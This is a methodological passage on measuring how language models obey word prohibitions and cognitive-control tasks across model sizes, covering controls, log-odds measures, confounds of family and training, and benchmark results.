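| Condition | Example | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | What is the capital of France? | P0 |
| Neutral mention | The word "Paris" has five letters. What is the capital of France? | PN |
| Prohibition | Do not use the word "Paris". What is the capital of France? | P1 |

The calculation is then:

effect of naming = logit(PN) − logit(P0)

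effect of forbidding = logit(PN) − logit(P1)

suppression strength = effect of forbidding − effect of naming

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 50% with no mention, 70% after a neutral mention and 50% under the ban. The mention raised the log-odds by 0.85, and the ban lowered them by the same amount. Because these effects cancel, suppression strength is zero and the model appears to have ignored the instruction.

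The neutral mention matters even more when comparing models of different sizes, because the effect of naming a word can itself change with size. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random words on seven Cerebras-GPT models, ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Naming a random word raised its log-odds against the right answer by 0.73 in the smallest model and by 2.18 in the largest. Larger Pythia models were also more prone to repeat random words than smaller ones.

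An effect like this could hide an improvement. Suppose that in a larger model a neutral mention raises "Paris" from 50% to 90%, while forbidding the word still lowers its log-odds by 0.85. P1 would be 79%, higher than the original 50%, so the ban would seem to have backfired even though its effect hasn't changed.

The effect of naming "Paris" may not grow in the same way, because the random words were very unlikely answers to begin with, whereas "Paris" is the right one. The trend also depended on what the context said about the word. When the context made a false claim, such as that Munich is the capital of Germany, the increase in the false answer's raw score fell from 9.69 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 2.30 in the largest. A study of prohibitions therefore has to measure the effect of naming on its own questions and in each of its models.

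A neutral mention is hard to write. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* used the prompt "Include white bear in the description" for its mention condition, which is a request for the words. The requested concept appeared in 48% of replies, compared with 10% when the prompt did not mention it and none when the prompt banned it. Comparing the request with the ban is a useful check that the model understands opposite instructions, but it does not isolate the effect of naming the concept. Permission ("you may use the word 'Paris'") has a similar problem, since the model could take it as a hint. It would be sensible to try several wordings, with the word in roughly the same place as in the ban, and check whether the results are similar.

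Another useful control is to ban an unrelated word, which tests whether any prohibition changes the answer, perhaps by making the model more hesitant. In the white bear study, when the model was told not to mention something else, such as flowers, the target concept appeared in 12% of replies, close to the 10% without any ban.

The unrelated ban and the neutral mention should be in separate prompts because they can interact. In one prompt from *Forbidden Facts*, the smallest Llama-2-chat model had to name the state that contains the Golden Gate Bridge without using the word "floor", and it gave "California" a probability of 96%. When the researchers described the model as an assistant "from California", the probability fell to 18%, even though "floor" was still the only forbidden word.

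### Reading probabilities or sampling replies

With an open model, a researcher can read P0 and P1 directly from the network, including probabilities so small that they would take thousands of replies to detect. The readings contain a little noise from rounding. When Rana ran the same prompts in different batches, the probabilities typically differed by 0.003, but the largest difference was 0.18.

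A more serious danger is reading the probability at the wrong point in the reply. If a chatbot begins with "Sure" and says "Paris" five words later, the probability of "Paris" as the first token is close to zero with or without a ban. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability with the option given in the written answer. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the two differed 51% of the time for Llama-2-chat with 7 billion parameters, 35% with 13 billion and 13% with 70 billion.

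Since the mismatch shrinks as the models grow, researchers who rely on first tokens could mistake better measurement for a change in inhibitory control. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers were more robust than first-token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, and recommended inspecting the written answers.

Other evidence favours using probabilities. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) tested whether models can tell plausible events from implausible ones. Log-probabilities gave consistent results across models, whereas most prompts asking for a judgement produced performance at or below chance. But that task measures how likely a model finds a given text, so it doesn't matter how the model would begin a reply. This does matter when testing prohibitions, because the test is about what the model will write. For short answers,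 one solution is to supply the opening "The answer is", read the probability of the next word, and check the result against a sample of freely written replies.

Each model also needs its own P0. On a set of maths problems, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma4-31B put nearly all its probability on one first token, while the base version spread it more widely. The base model's P0 would therefore be a poor guide to what the instruction-tuned model would have said.

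Rana's software used a common sampling setting called top-p, with a value of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% probability. A forbidden word with a probability of 5% will therefore never appear if another word has 92%, and a forbidden word with 92% will appear every time. Failure rates from such samples only approximate P1. To estimate the model's own probabilities, a study should turn this filter off and leave the temperature at 1.

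Sampling is usually the better choice for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of answering "Paris" depends on that reasoning, which differs from run to run. P1 is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced, so measuring the probability in a single run isn't enough.

### When a closed model gives no probabilities

If a developer does not make probabilities available, researchers can run each prompt many times, with and without the ban, and count the replies that contain the word. The difficulty is that log-odds are infinite when the count is zero or includes every reply. A common correction adds half a reply to each side, so that if k of n replies contain the word,

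estimated log-odds = ln((k + 0.5) / (n − k + 0.5))

The correction avoids infinite values but caps the suppression score. With 16 replies per condition, the highest possible score is 7.0, which a model gets by saying the word in all 16 replies without the ban and in none with it. In *Forbidden Facts*, 7.0 was the average for the smallest Llama-2-chat model. The two larger models averaged 9.8 and 8.7, so with 16 replies both would score at or near the cap, and a researcher might see a plateau caused entirely by the number of replies. With 200 replies per condition, the cap rises to 12.0. Because the cap depends on the number of replies, every model should get the same number.

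Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty about individual questions. A model that breaks a ban in none of 16 replies could still have a true failure rate as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Combining many questions helps, provided the researcher doesn't use the same replies to select the questions and to estimate P0. Some of the questions on which all 16 replies contained the word will have got there by luck, so an average P0 estimated from those replies will be too high. Estimating P0 from a fresh set of replies to the chosen questions removes this bias.

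In their Taboo experiments, Candussio and colleagues counted how many of 194 descriptions, each limited to 30 words, broke the rules. For Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, the share that did fell from 66% without the list of forbidden words to 9% with it, which gives an estimated suppression strength of about 3.0. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning turned off, the share fell from 75% to 28%, or about 2.1.

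With reasoning turned on, gpt-oss-20b broke the rules in fewer than 3% of descriptions under the ban, and its suppression strength was between 4.3 and 4.7. Turning on reasoning therefore made more difference than switching between the two models. The comparison between the models is not evidence about size, because they come from different developers.

Here P0 and P1 refer to a whole description instead of a single word. A longer description gives the model more chances to use a forbidden word, which raises both. If larger models tend to write longer replies, their failure rates could rise for that reason alone, so a study that counts failures in free text should hold the length fixed.

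## Choosing models so that size is not confused with family or training

The easiest way to look for an effect of size is to give models of different sizes the same bans and plot the results by size. Mann and colleagues did this in November 2025 with nine open models, ranging from GPT-2 Small, with about 124 million parameters, to two models with about 20 billion, more than a hundred times as many. But these models also differ in almost everything else that could affect how they respond to a ban.

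### The White Bear study

Mann and colleagues used templates to write ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts. Each prompt contains a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and distractor text. In one prompt, the topic is animals on a farm, the instruction is "Do not mention sheep", and the distractor is about cows and pigs. The distractor is meant to put the model under something like the mental load that makes suppression harder for people.

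Distractors ran from zero to 1,024 tokens and came in three types. Semantic distractors were about the topic, syntactic ones were grammatical filler with little meaning, and repetition restated the surrounding text. After the distractor, Mann and colleagues read off the probability that the next token would be the forbidden word. Their main measure, which they call rebound, compares this with the probability after the longest 5% of distractors:

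rebound = log₂(probability after this distractor) − average log₂(probability after the longest distractors)

Rebound is in bits, and each bit doubles the word's probability. A rebound of 3 bits means the word is eight times as likely as after a very long distractor.

Rebound was highest soon after the ban. Semantic distractors generally produced the most rebound and repetition the least. Mann and colleagues report that rebound was brief in the small models and lasted longer in the mid-sized ones. GPT-OSS-20B was an outlier. It showed almost no rebound, and sometimes negative rebound, meaning the forbidden word was less likely just after the ban than much later.

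In the table below, "rebound halves at" is the length of semantic distractor at which rebound has dropped to half its peak, on a scale from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest). The last column shows each model's average rebound relative to Bloom-560M, from a regression that adjusts for distractor length and type.

| Model | Parameters | Year | Post-trained? | Rebound halves at | Average rebound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
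| GPT-2 Small | 0.12 billion | 2019 | No | 0.09 | −3.4 |
| LFM2-350M | 0.35 billion | 2025 | Yes | 0.06 | −4.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.41 billion | 2023 | No | 0.06 | −4.8 |
| Bloom-560M | 0.56 billion | 2022 | No | 0.13 | 0 |
| OPT-2.7B | 2.7 billion | 2022 | No | 0.20 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 2024 | Yes | 0.15 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 2025 | Yes | 0.06 | −1.6 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 2022 | No | 0.12 | +0.4 |
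| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 2025 | Yes | 0.05 | −10.7 |

The pattern in persistence is fairly loose. Rebound lasted longest in OPT-2.7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but in Qwen3-14B it faded as quickly as in the two models with around 400 million parameters. With syntactic distractors, Qwen3-14B's figure was 0.18. The distractor lengths also increased in powers of two, so there were only about a dozen. If the prompts were spread evenly over them, the gap between 0.05 and 0.13 is about one step.

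### What else differs between the nine models

GPT-NeoX-20B has about 36 times as many parameters as Bloom-560M, yet their average rebound differs by only 0.4 bits, which is not statistically significant in the more cautious of the two regressions. GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-OSS-20B differ by 11 bits, a factor of about 2,000, even though they are almost the same size, so parameter count does not explain the difference.

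Several differences could explain why GPT-OSS-20B is an outlier. GPT-NeoX-20B is a base model from 2022, while GPT-OSS-20B came out three years later with a different architecture and post-training for reasoning. Mann and colleagues suggest that synthetic training data or the architecture might explain the outlier, but they can't check because no other model in the study shares these features. Post-training is also confounded with release year, since the five models from 2023 or earlier are all base models and the four later ones are all post-trained. LFM2-350M also isn't a standard transformer, because it does part of its processing with short convolutions.

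More prompts would not solve this problem. Thousands of prompts give a precise estimate for each model, but any conclusion about how size affects models in general would still rest on only nine of them. The regression gives each model its own coefficient and has no term for size. Adding one wouldn't help, because the separate coefficients already account for every average difference between the models, including any due to size.

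The same caution applies to the study's second experiment, on what Mann and colleagues call polarity discrimination. For each word, they wrote a neutral and a negative continuation and measured how much more probable the neutral one was under the model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 11.3 bits and Bloom-560M 10.1, ahead of Qwen3-14B at 6.5 and GPT-NeoX-20B at 5.7. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is newer than GPT-NeoX-20B and has had instruction tuning, and either difference could explain its higher score, so these results don't show that larger models are worse at telling the two continuations apart.

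Polarity discrimination also does not measure suppression, since a model can distinguish neutral from negative text and still break a ban. Mann and colleagues report that it correlates with how long rebound lasts (r ≈ 0.44). If that figure comes from the nine models, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in four.

### Why rebound may not be a failure of suppression

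Even within a single model, rebound may have nothing to do with the ban. Mann and colleagues assume that a long distractor removes the effect of the instruction and reveals the word's natural probability. But it also removes the effect of mentioning the word, and probably much of the effect of the topic. A model that ignored the ban in "Do not mention sheep" could still assign "sheep" a higher probability just after that sentence than a thousand tokens later, and so show rebound without any suppression.

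This could easily be happening in the base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B might then show no rebound because it is the only one of the nine that follows the ban well, or because a chat model rarely puts a bare noun at that point in the text, whatever the prompt forbids.

The study's second measure compares each prompt with a matching one that leaves out the instruction. This removes both the ban and the mention, so without a neutral mention the comparison can't separate their effects either.

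The definition of rebound also makes one of the study's claims hard to interpret. Mann and colleagues write in the abstract that rebound intensifies with longer distractors, but by definition rebound averages zero for the longest distractors, and in most cases it had halved within the shortest fifth of the range. In the abstract of the eScholarship version, they mention only the type of distractor, not its length.

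The White Bear study is therefore good evidence that open models respond very differently to the same bans, but it provides little evidence about the effect of size.

### Training can matter more than size

The Taboo experiments by Candussio and colleagues show that the choice of models and settings can reverse an apparent trend. Gemma-3-4B complied with the ban in 91.2% of its descriptions, and GPT-OSS-20B in 72.2% with reasoning off and 97.4% with reasoning on. Someone who tested GPT-OSS-20B only with reasoning off would conclude that the larger model is much worse at following the ban, even though it does better than Gemma-3-4B with reasoning on.

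Reasoning may not account for all of the increase from 72.2% to 97.4%. Candussio and colleagues applied a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, only when reasoning was on, to stop GPT-OSS-20B from getting stuck in loops during long reasoning. In common software such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, this penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt, and the prompt lists the forbidden words. If that happened here, the penalty helped the model avoid those words. A token with a score of 20 would drop to 16.7, and if the other scores stayed the same, its odds would fall by a factor of about 28.

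The setting without reasoning is also unnatural for GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI trained the model to reason before answering, so Candussio and colleagues had to insert a marker that made it skip to its final answer. A fairer comparison would apply the penalty in both conditions or in neither, and include a model trained to answer directly.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, varied the training while keeping model size the same. Their benchmark, MathIF, consists of 420 maths problems, each with one to three extra instructions that a program can check. Some instructions forbid a keyword or commas, but others set the length, language or layout of the answer. MathIF therefore measures instruction following in general rather than inhibitory control.

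Fu and colleagues retrained four of Alibaba's Qwen models for mathematical reasoning. In some versions the model imitated solutions written by a stronger model, in others it learned by reinforcement learning, and one version combined the two. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each model followed every instruction:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
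|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Imitation | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 9.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for format | 11.0 | 14.5 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Fifteen of the sixteen retrained models followed instructions less well than their base models. The exception is the 1.5-billion-parameter model that was also rewarded for marking off its reasoning correctly. Many of the changes are tiny (the drop from 10.0% to 9.5% is two problems out of 420), but the number of problems on which Qwen2.5-7B followed every instruction fell from 67 to 33 after imitation training.

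These results also show how training can hide an effect of size. Before retraining, Qwen2.5-7B was six points ahead of Qwen2.5-1.5B. After imitation, they had exactly the same score. A researcher who tested only those retrained versions would find no effect of size, and one who compared the small base model with the large retrained one would find that performance gets worse. (Scores around 8% may be close to the minimum, since a model can satisfy some instructions by accident, and this would also push the two sizes together.)

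Released models vary just as much. Fu and colleagues tested six 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, whose scores ranged from 15.5% to 43.8%, a gap of 28 points. Scores for the six Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, span 23 points. On this benchmark, training differences among models of the same size affected scores more than a fiftyfold increase in size within one family. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, built on Llama, scored 41.4%, slightly below Qwen3-4B at 44.0%.

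Reasoning improved compliance in the Taboo study, while training for reasoning reduced it in MathIF, but the experiments made different comparisons. The Taboo study turned reasoning on and off in one model, whereas the retraining experiments changed the models themselves. Long reasoning can also put a lot of text between an instruction and the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although it solved fewer of the maths problems. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reports that larger models were better at following instructions about the reasoning text itself, but that compliance was lower with longer reasoning and more post-training.

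A comparison can also hold size roughly constant and vary the family. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using bans that described a concept without naming it. The bans left a recoverable trace of the concept in all three models, and the late-layer trace was strongest in Llama. This kind of comparison can show that a finding isn't limited to one family, but it can't show how size affects the finding.

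### How pooling families can reverse a trend

Differences between families can even make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose two families have these failure rates (the numbers are invented):

| | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion | 20 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 10% | 8% | 6% | – | – |
| Family B | – | – | 30% | 25% | 20% |

Larger models fail less often in both families. But family B fails more often overall, perhaps because of its post-training, and it also contains the largest models. A single line through all six points therefore slopes upwards, and the researcher would report inverse scaling even though neither family shows it, an example of Simpson's paradox.

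One of the two models with 8 billion parameters fails 6% of the time and the other 30%, so something other than size must have a large effect. If family B had started at 20 billion parameters, we could not have seen this. Choosing families whose sizes overlap is useful because it shows directly how much families differ at the same size.

A regression can recover the trend within each family if it gives each family its own intercept, meaning its own starting level. Fitting straight lines to the log-odds of failure in this example gives the following results:

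| Regression | Effect of a tenfold increase in size on the odds of failure |
|---|---|
| One line for all six models | Multiplied by 1.9 |
| Separate intercepts, same slope | Divided by 1.8 |
| Separate intercepts and slopes, family A | Divided by 1.8 |
| Separate intercepts and slopes, family B | Divided by 1.8 |

Family B's failure rate falls by ten percentage points and family A's by four, but the two families improve at almost the same rate in log-odds. Family B's decline is steeper in percentage points because its failure rate starts higher, which is one reason to fit the regression to log-odds.

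### Selecting models for a fair comparison

The best way to avoid confusing size with family or training is to choose several sizes from each of several families. Two sizes are enough to show a difference, but three or four are better because one model's odd result then has less influence. A reasonable design might use three families with four sizes each and test the base and post-trained versions of every model, for a total of 24 models.

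Testing both the base and post-trained versions of each model shows whether size has an effect before post-training, and whether post-training changes that effect. If larger models do better only after post-training, the developer may have trained them differently, or larger models may benefit more from the same training. For a fair comparison, base models need some help, such as a few worked examples of bans.

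The post-trained versions should match as closely as possible. A comparison across sizes should not mix instruction-tuned models with reasoning models. If a model can either reason first or answer directly, it should use the same mode at every size, with the same length limit and sampling settings. Otherwise, an effect like the one in the Taboo study could be mistaken for an effect of size.

Using only base models would remove differences in post-training but not the other differences between families. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters and tried to predict their scores on 12 benchmarks. Predictions based on size and number of training tokens improved by 3 to 28%, in relative terms, when they added details of the architecture and training data. None of the benchmarks tested prohibitions, so the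 improvement may be larger or smaller there, but architecture and training data probably affect performance on prohibitions too.

Mixture-of-experts models can be measured by two sizes, because each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. GPT-OSS-20B has about 21 billion parameters in total but uses only about 3.6 billion for each token, so it is five times the size of Gemma-3-4B by total parameters but slightly smaller by active parameters. Neither measure is right in general, because the total limits how much a model can store and the active count determines how much computation it does for each token.

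A study can avoid choosing between total and active parameters as its measure of size by building its main curve from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. If it includes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it should run the analysis with both counts and report whether the conclusion changes.

### A regression that separates size from family

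With suitable models, a regression can take the form:

log-odds of failure = a_f + b_f × log₁₀(parameters) + c × log₁₀(training tokens)

The intercept a_f is the general level of failure in family f, and the slope b_f is the effect of size in that family. The third term allows for differences in the amount of training data. Base and post-trained versions count as separate families, as in Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*. (Suppression strength can replace the log-odds of failure if the study has measured it.)

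The regression has no separate term for training compute. For dense models, compute in floating-point operations is approximately six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so it adds no new information once the regression includes both. A researcher interested in compute can use it in place of the other two, but this assumes that additional compute has the same effect whether it is used for a larger model or more data.

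Separating the effect of size from that of data also requires models in which the two vary independently. The main Pythia models were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the effect of data can't be estimated within that family. Cerebras-GPT models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so data grew with size and any trend within the family could be due to either. Including both families in the regression helps a little, but the estimate then depends on data affecting both families in the same way.

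Other measurements suggest that each family often needs its own slope. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, using models from five families. The classifiers' error fell steadily with model size in every family, but each doubling in size reduced it by 24% in Qwen3.5 and by 7% in Ministral-3. Over a tenfold increase in size, the reductions are 60% and 21%. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) likewise found that the effects of extra parameters and data often differ greatly between families.

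Slopes are hard to estimate from a few models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) gives every family its own intercept and slope, but Maia Polo and colleagues note that such fits often use only three to five models per family. They let only the intercepts vary and assume that all families share the same slopes. This simpler approach seems to be enough for good predictions. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), a simple regression with compute and a separate intercept for each family predicted benchmark scores slightly better than the more complex method the paper proposes.

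But predicting benchmark scores well is a different goal from finding out whether size improves inhibitory control. If failures fall with size in one family and rise in another, a shared slope could be near zero, making it look as if size has no effect in either. A multilevel model is a compromise. It estimates a slope for each family but pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. With only two or three families, even this leaves a lot of doubt about how size would affect failures in another family, so any such estimate should be shown with a plot that has a separate line for each family.

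### What can still differ within a family

Comparing sizes within a family removes many differences, but developers don't always train small and large models in the same way. For example, Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 13 trillion tokens, the 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion and the 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion. It also trained the two smaller models by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities instead of learning only from the text. Distillation might therefore affect the smaller models' behaviour, including how strongly they favour the obvious answer, in ways that training on text alone would not.

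Developers can also use distillation in post-training. Alibaba put Qwen3-32B through a full sequence of reinforcement learning and other steps, but distilled the smaller dense Qwen3 models from larger ones. In the MathIF results, Qwen3-14B followed every instruction on 50.7% of problems and Qwen3-32B on 43.8%. The difference in training may partly explain why the larger model scored lower, although Qwen3-8B also scored lower than Qwen3-4B, and Alibaba distilled both.

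A family-specific intercept can't correct for these differences because they occur within the family. The regression can include token counts, if the developer publishes them, and whether each model was distilled. But if a developer distils all its small models and none of its large ones, the effects of distillation and size will be nearly impossible to tell apart. It is better to look for a family without this pattern, or to check whether the trend holds among the distilled models alone.

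Research families such as Pythia avoid many of these problems because their developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. Even so, when every model is trained on 300 billion tokens, the smallest get far more data per parameter than the largest, and the largest use far more compute. Giving each model the same number of tokens per parameter would fix the first imbalance, but the larger models would then be trained on more text. Models of different sizes can't match on tokens, tokens per parameter and compute all at once, so researchers have to report which of these they held constant.

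## What Stroop, flanker, go/no-go and constraint tests show across sizes

*CogBattery* is one of the few tests of inhibition to cover a wide range of model sizes. It gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models from 23 families, with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, and compared their answers with published human data. Three of the tasks (Stroop, flanker and go/no-go) involve holding back a response. Other researchers have given models increasingly long lists of instructions and counted how many they follow. The largest models often do best in both kinds of test, but it is hard to tell how much of their advantage is due to size, or to inhibition.

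### The tasks in text form

| Task | A typical trial | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | The word is "red" and its colour label is "blue". Give the label. | Blue | Red |
| Flanker | Which way does the middle arrow point? → → ← → → | Left | Right |
| Go/no-go | Write PRESS for green and WITHHOLD for any other colour. The colour is blue. | WITHHOLD | PRESS |

A Stroop trial is congruent when the word and the label match, and a flanker trial is congruent when all the arrows point the same way. Trials with conflicting cues are incongruent. Interference is the drop in accuracy from congruent to incongruent trials.

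People do the original tasks under time pressure, and conflict mostly slows them down rather than causing errors. Nobody tested people on the text versions, which have no deadline. Some human errors surely come from rushing, so people would probably score higher with no time limit. The human figures are therefore a lenient standard for the models.

### Stroop interference and model size

On congruent Stroop trials, the models in *CogBattery* were right 92.6% of the time and people 97.6%. On incongruent trials, the models fell to 55.5% and people only to 92.5%. Interference was therefore 37.1 percentage points in models and 5.1 in people. In most of their errors, the models gave the word itself. They did this on 37.6% of incongruent trials, either from interference or from confusing the word with the label.

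Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, interference exceeded the human figure by an average of only 4.3 points (95% confidence interval −3.1 to 14.2). The average excess across all 54 models was 32.0 points, which implies an average of about 37.5 points for the other 45.

The researchers regressed interference on the logarithm of parameter count, controlling for model family and for whether a model reasons before answering. The slope was not reliably different from zero, although the results above look like a large effect of size.

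These results are compatible because they use different comparisons. The gap between the nine large models and the rest reflects every difference between the two groups, including how developers trained them. A regression that allows for family relies more on comparing sizes within a family, and 54 models from 23 families is fewer than three per family on average. With so little data, an unreliable slope doesn't mean that size has no effect.

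The results from the nine large models don't settle the question either. The confidence interval for their average interference runs from 2 to 19 points, or from less than half the human figure to nearly four times it. The models also differ a lot. Only three of them showed more interference than people, and those three must have exceeded the human figure by at least 13 points on average to produce the overall average. Replacing one or two of those three with other large models could change the result considerably.

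Short trials may also make large models look better than they are. Neuroscience News reports on an experiment in which models had to name the font colours in a list of colour words. GPT-4o was right 91% of the time on very short lists, but only 15% of the time on lists of 40 words. Models might simply lose their place in a long list, so the drop is evidence of interference only to the extent that accuracy holds up on equally long lists of words printed in the colours they name. Still, if a study uses only single words, its largest models could all score near 100%, and it would miss differences that would appear in a harder version.

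### Flanker results and the problem of guessing

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) used letters instead of arrows. In one version, they gave the model a string such as C C C B C C C, and it had to answer "YES" if the middle letter was C and "NO" if it was B. They tested two sizes of instruction-tuned model from each of three families: Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion). They gave each model thirty variations of the prompt because small changes in wording can affect the answers.

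The six models did well on congruent strings but got only 40 to 60% of incongruent ones right, compared with 93 to 96% for people. Their scores on incongruent strings therefore differed by at most about 20 points, and even the 72-billion-parameter model scored far below people. The models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

The comparison between sizes is also flawed because De Langis and colleagues compressed only the models with 27 billion or more parameters to 4-bit precision, to fit them on the available hardware. If compression hurt their performance, the comparison understates any benefit of size.

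With two possible answers, 50% is what guessing would produce, but these models were not simply guessing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 94.4% on congruent strings and 47.1% on incongruent ones, whereas a model that guessed would get half of both right. We can get a rough idea of what it was doing by assuming that on each trial it follows the middle letter with probability m, follows the flankers with probability f, and guesses with probability g:

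congruent accuracy = m + f + g/2

incongruent accuracy = m + g/2

Interference is the difference between the two, which is f, the share of trials on which the flankers decide the answer. The other two shares follow from m + f + g = 1. Applied to the two models that de Langis and colleagues compared with and without reasoning, this gives (with rounding):

| Model | Congruent | Incongruent | Follows middle letter | Follows flankers | Guesses |
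|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4% | 47.1% | 42% | 47% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 97.7% | 91.0% | 89% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 91.7% | 63.8% | 56% | 28% | 17% |
| The same Qwen model with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98% | 1% | 1% |

Reasoning almost eliminated the interference. The 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning did far better on incongruent strings than the 32-billion-parameter model without it. The reasoning version of Llama is a separately trained model, whereas Qwen's reasoning can be turned on and off. The models often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens to solve a problem that takes a person less than half a second. Their reasoning was just as long for congruent strings, where any letter gives the right answer.

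Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models that accept images on 4,410 problems, including Stropp, flanker and more realistic variants. They concluded that more computation helps models resolve conflicts, but a model can use more computation either because it is larger or because it reasons for longer. Only a comparison of larger and smaller networks, with the amount of reasoning held fixed, is evidence about the effect of size.

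Interference can also mislead when models are weak. In the equations, a model that guesses on every trial has an f of zero, so it shows no interference. In *CogBattery*, which used arrows, only 18 of the 54 models were reliably better than chance on congruent flanker trials. All the arrows point the same way on those trials, so a model doesn't need to find the middle one. The other 36 models must therefore have had some more basic difficulty, such as turning arrows into the words "LEFT" and "RIGHT".

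Flanker interference averaged 12.5 points across all 54 models and 5.9 points in people, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Among the 18 models that beat chance, interference was about 38 points, 31.9 more than in people. This is in line with the 28 and 47 points in the table above for models without reasoning.

Guessing can also distort the trend in interference across model sizes. Suppose a small model guesses and scores 50% on both congruent and incongruent trials, a medium-sized model scores 95% on congruent trials and 50% on incongruent ones, and a large model scores 99% and 95%. Their interference is 0, 45 and 4 points. A researcher who tested only the small and medium models would conclude that control gets worse with size, although the medium model had only learned to read the arrows. Accuracy on incongruent trials alone would show no change between those two models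 and then a jump for the large one. Studies should therefore report both accuracies instead of only the difference.

This is probably less of a problem for the Stroop results, because 51 of the 54 models beat chance on congruent Stroop trials.

### Changing rules and withholding responses

De Langis and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which. They have to work out the rule from feedback, and it changes without warning. Carrying on with the old rule after a change is a failure to inhibit it. The table shows how often each model sorted correctly, with the smaller model's score before the larger one's:

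| Family | Basic instructions | With a suggested strategy | With strategy and headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 31%, 31% | 28%, 50% | 33%, 40% |
| Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion) | 12%, 31% | 34%, 41% | 22%, 20% |
| Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion) | 30%, 32% | 39%, 48% | 30%, 52% |

The larger model did better in seven of the nine comparisons, although many of the differences are within the margin of error. Healthy adults get about 77% right.

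The models followed the old rule in at most 10% of their answers, slightly less than the 12% in people, and most of their mistakes were of other kinds, so the larger models' higher scores are not evidence that they are better at inhibiting the old rule. De Langis and colleagues note that the models rarely learned a rule well enough to persist with it. Many of the scores are close to one third, which is what a model would get by choosing among the three rules at random. The gains from size also depend on the instructions. The larger Llama model did no better than the smaller one with the basic instructions but scored 22 points higher when the instructions suggested a strategy, so it may simply have been better at using the advice.

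Of these tests, go/no-go is the one on which large models look best. In *CogBattery*, people wrongly pressed on 21.4% of no-go trials, while none of the nine largest models ever did. Across all 54 models, the average error rate on these trials was 25.4%, which is not reliably different from the human rate.

The text version of the go/no-go task has no time pressure and no prepared movement to stop, so zero errors doesn't mean that large models have better inhibitory control than people. A model that always wrote WITHHOLD would also produce no false alarms, but 45 of the 54 models wrote PRESS reliably more often for the go colour than for other colours. Once several models reach zero errors, the task can't show which of them has more control.

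### Adding more instructions

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) tests how well models follow instructions as the number of instructions grows. A model writes a document from an outline in which each section has its own requirements, such as writing in German, using a certain word at least three times or discussing a certain event. The score is mostly the share of requirements the model meets. Each of 17 models wrote every document eight times.

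OpenAI's GPT-5.5 held up well as requirements were added, while GPT-5 nano did not:

| Model | Short documents, fewest requirements | Short documents, most | Long documents, fewest | Long documents, most | No outline (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

Part of the decline came from requirements that applied to other parts of the document. Goldstein and colleagues compared sections that had the same number of requirements as the number elsewhere in the document increased. With each step up in the document's total, the section score fell by 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

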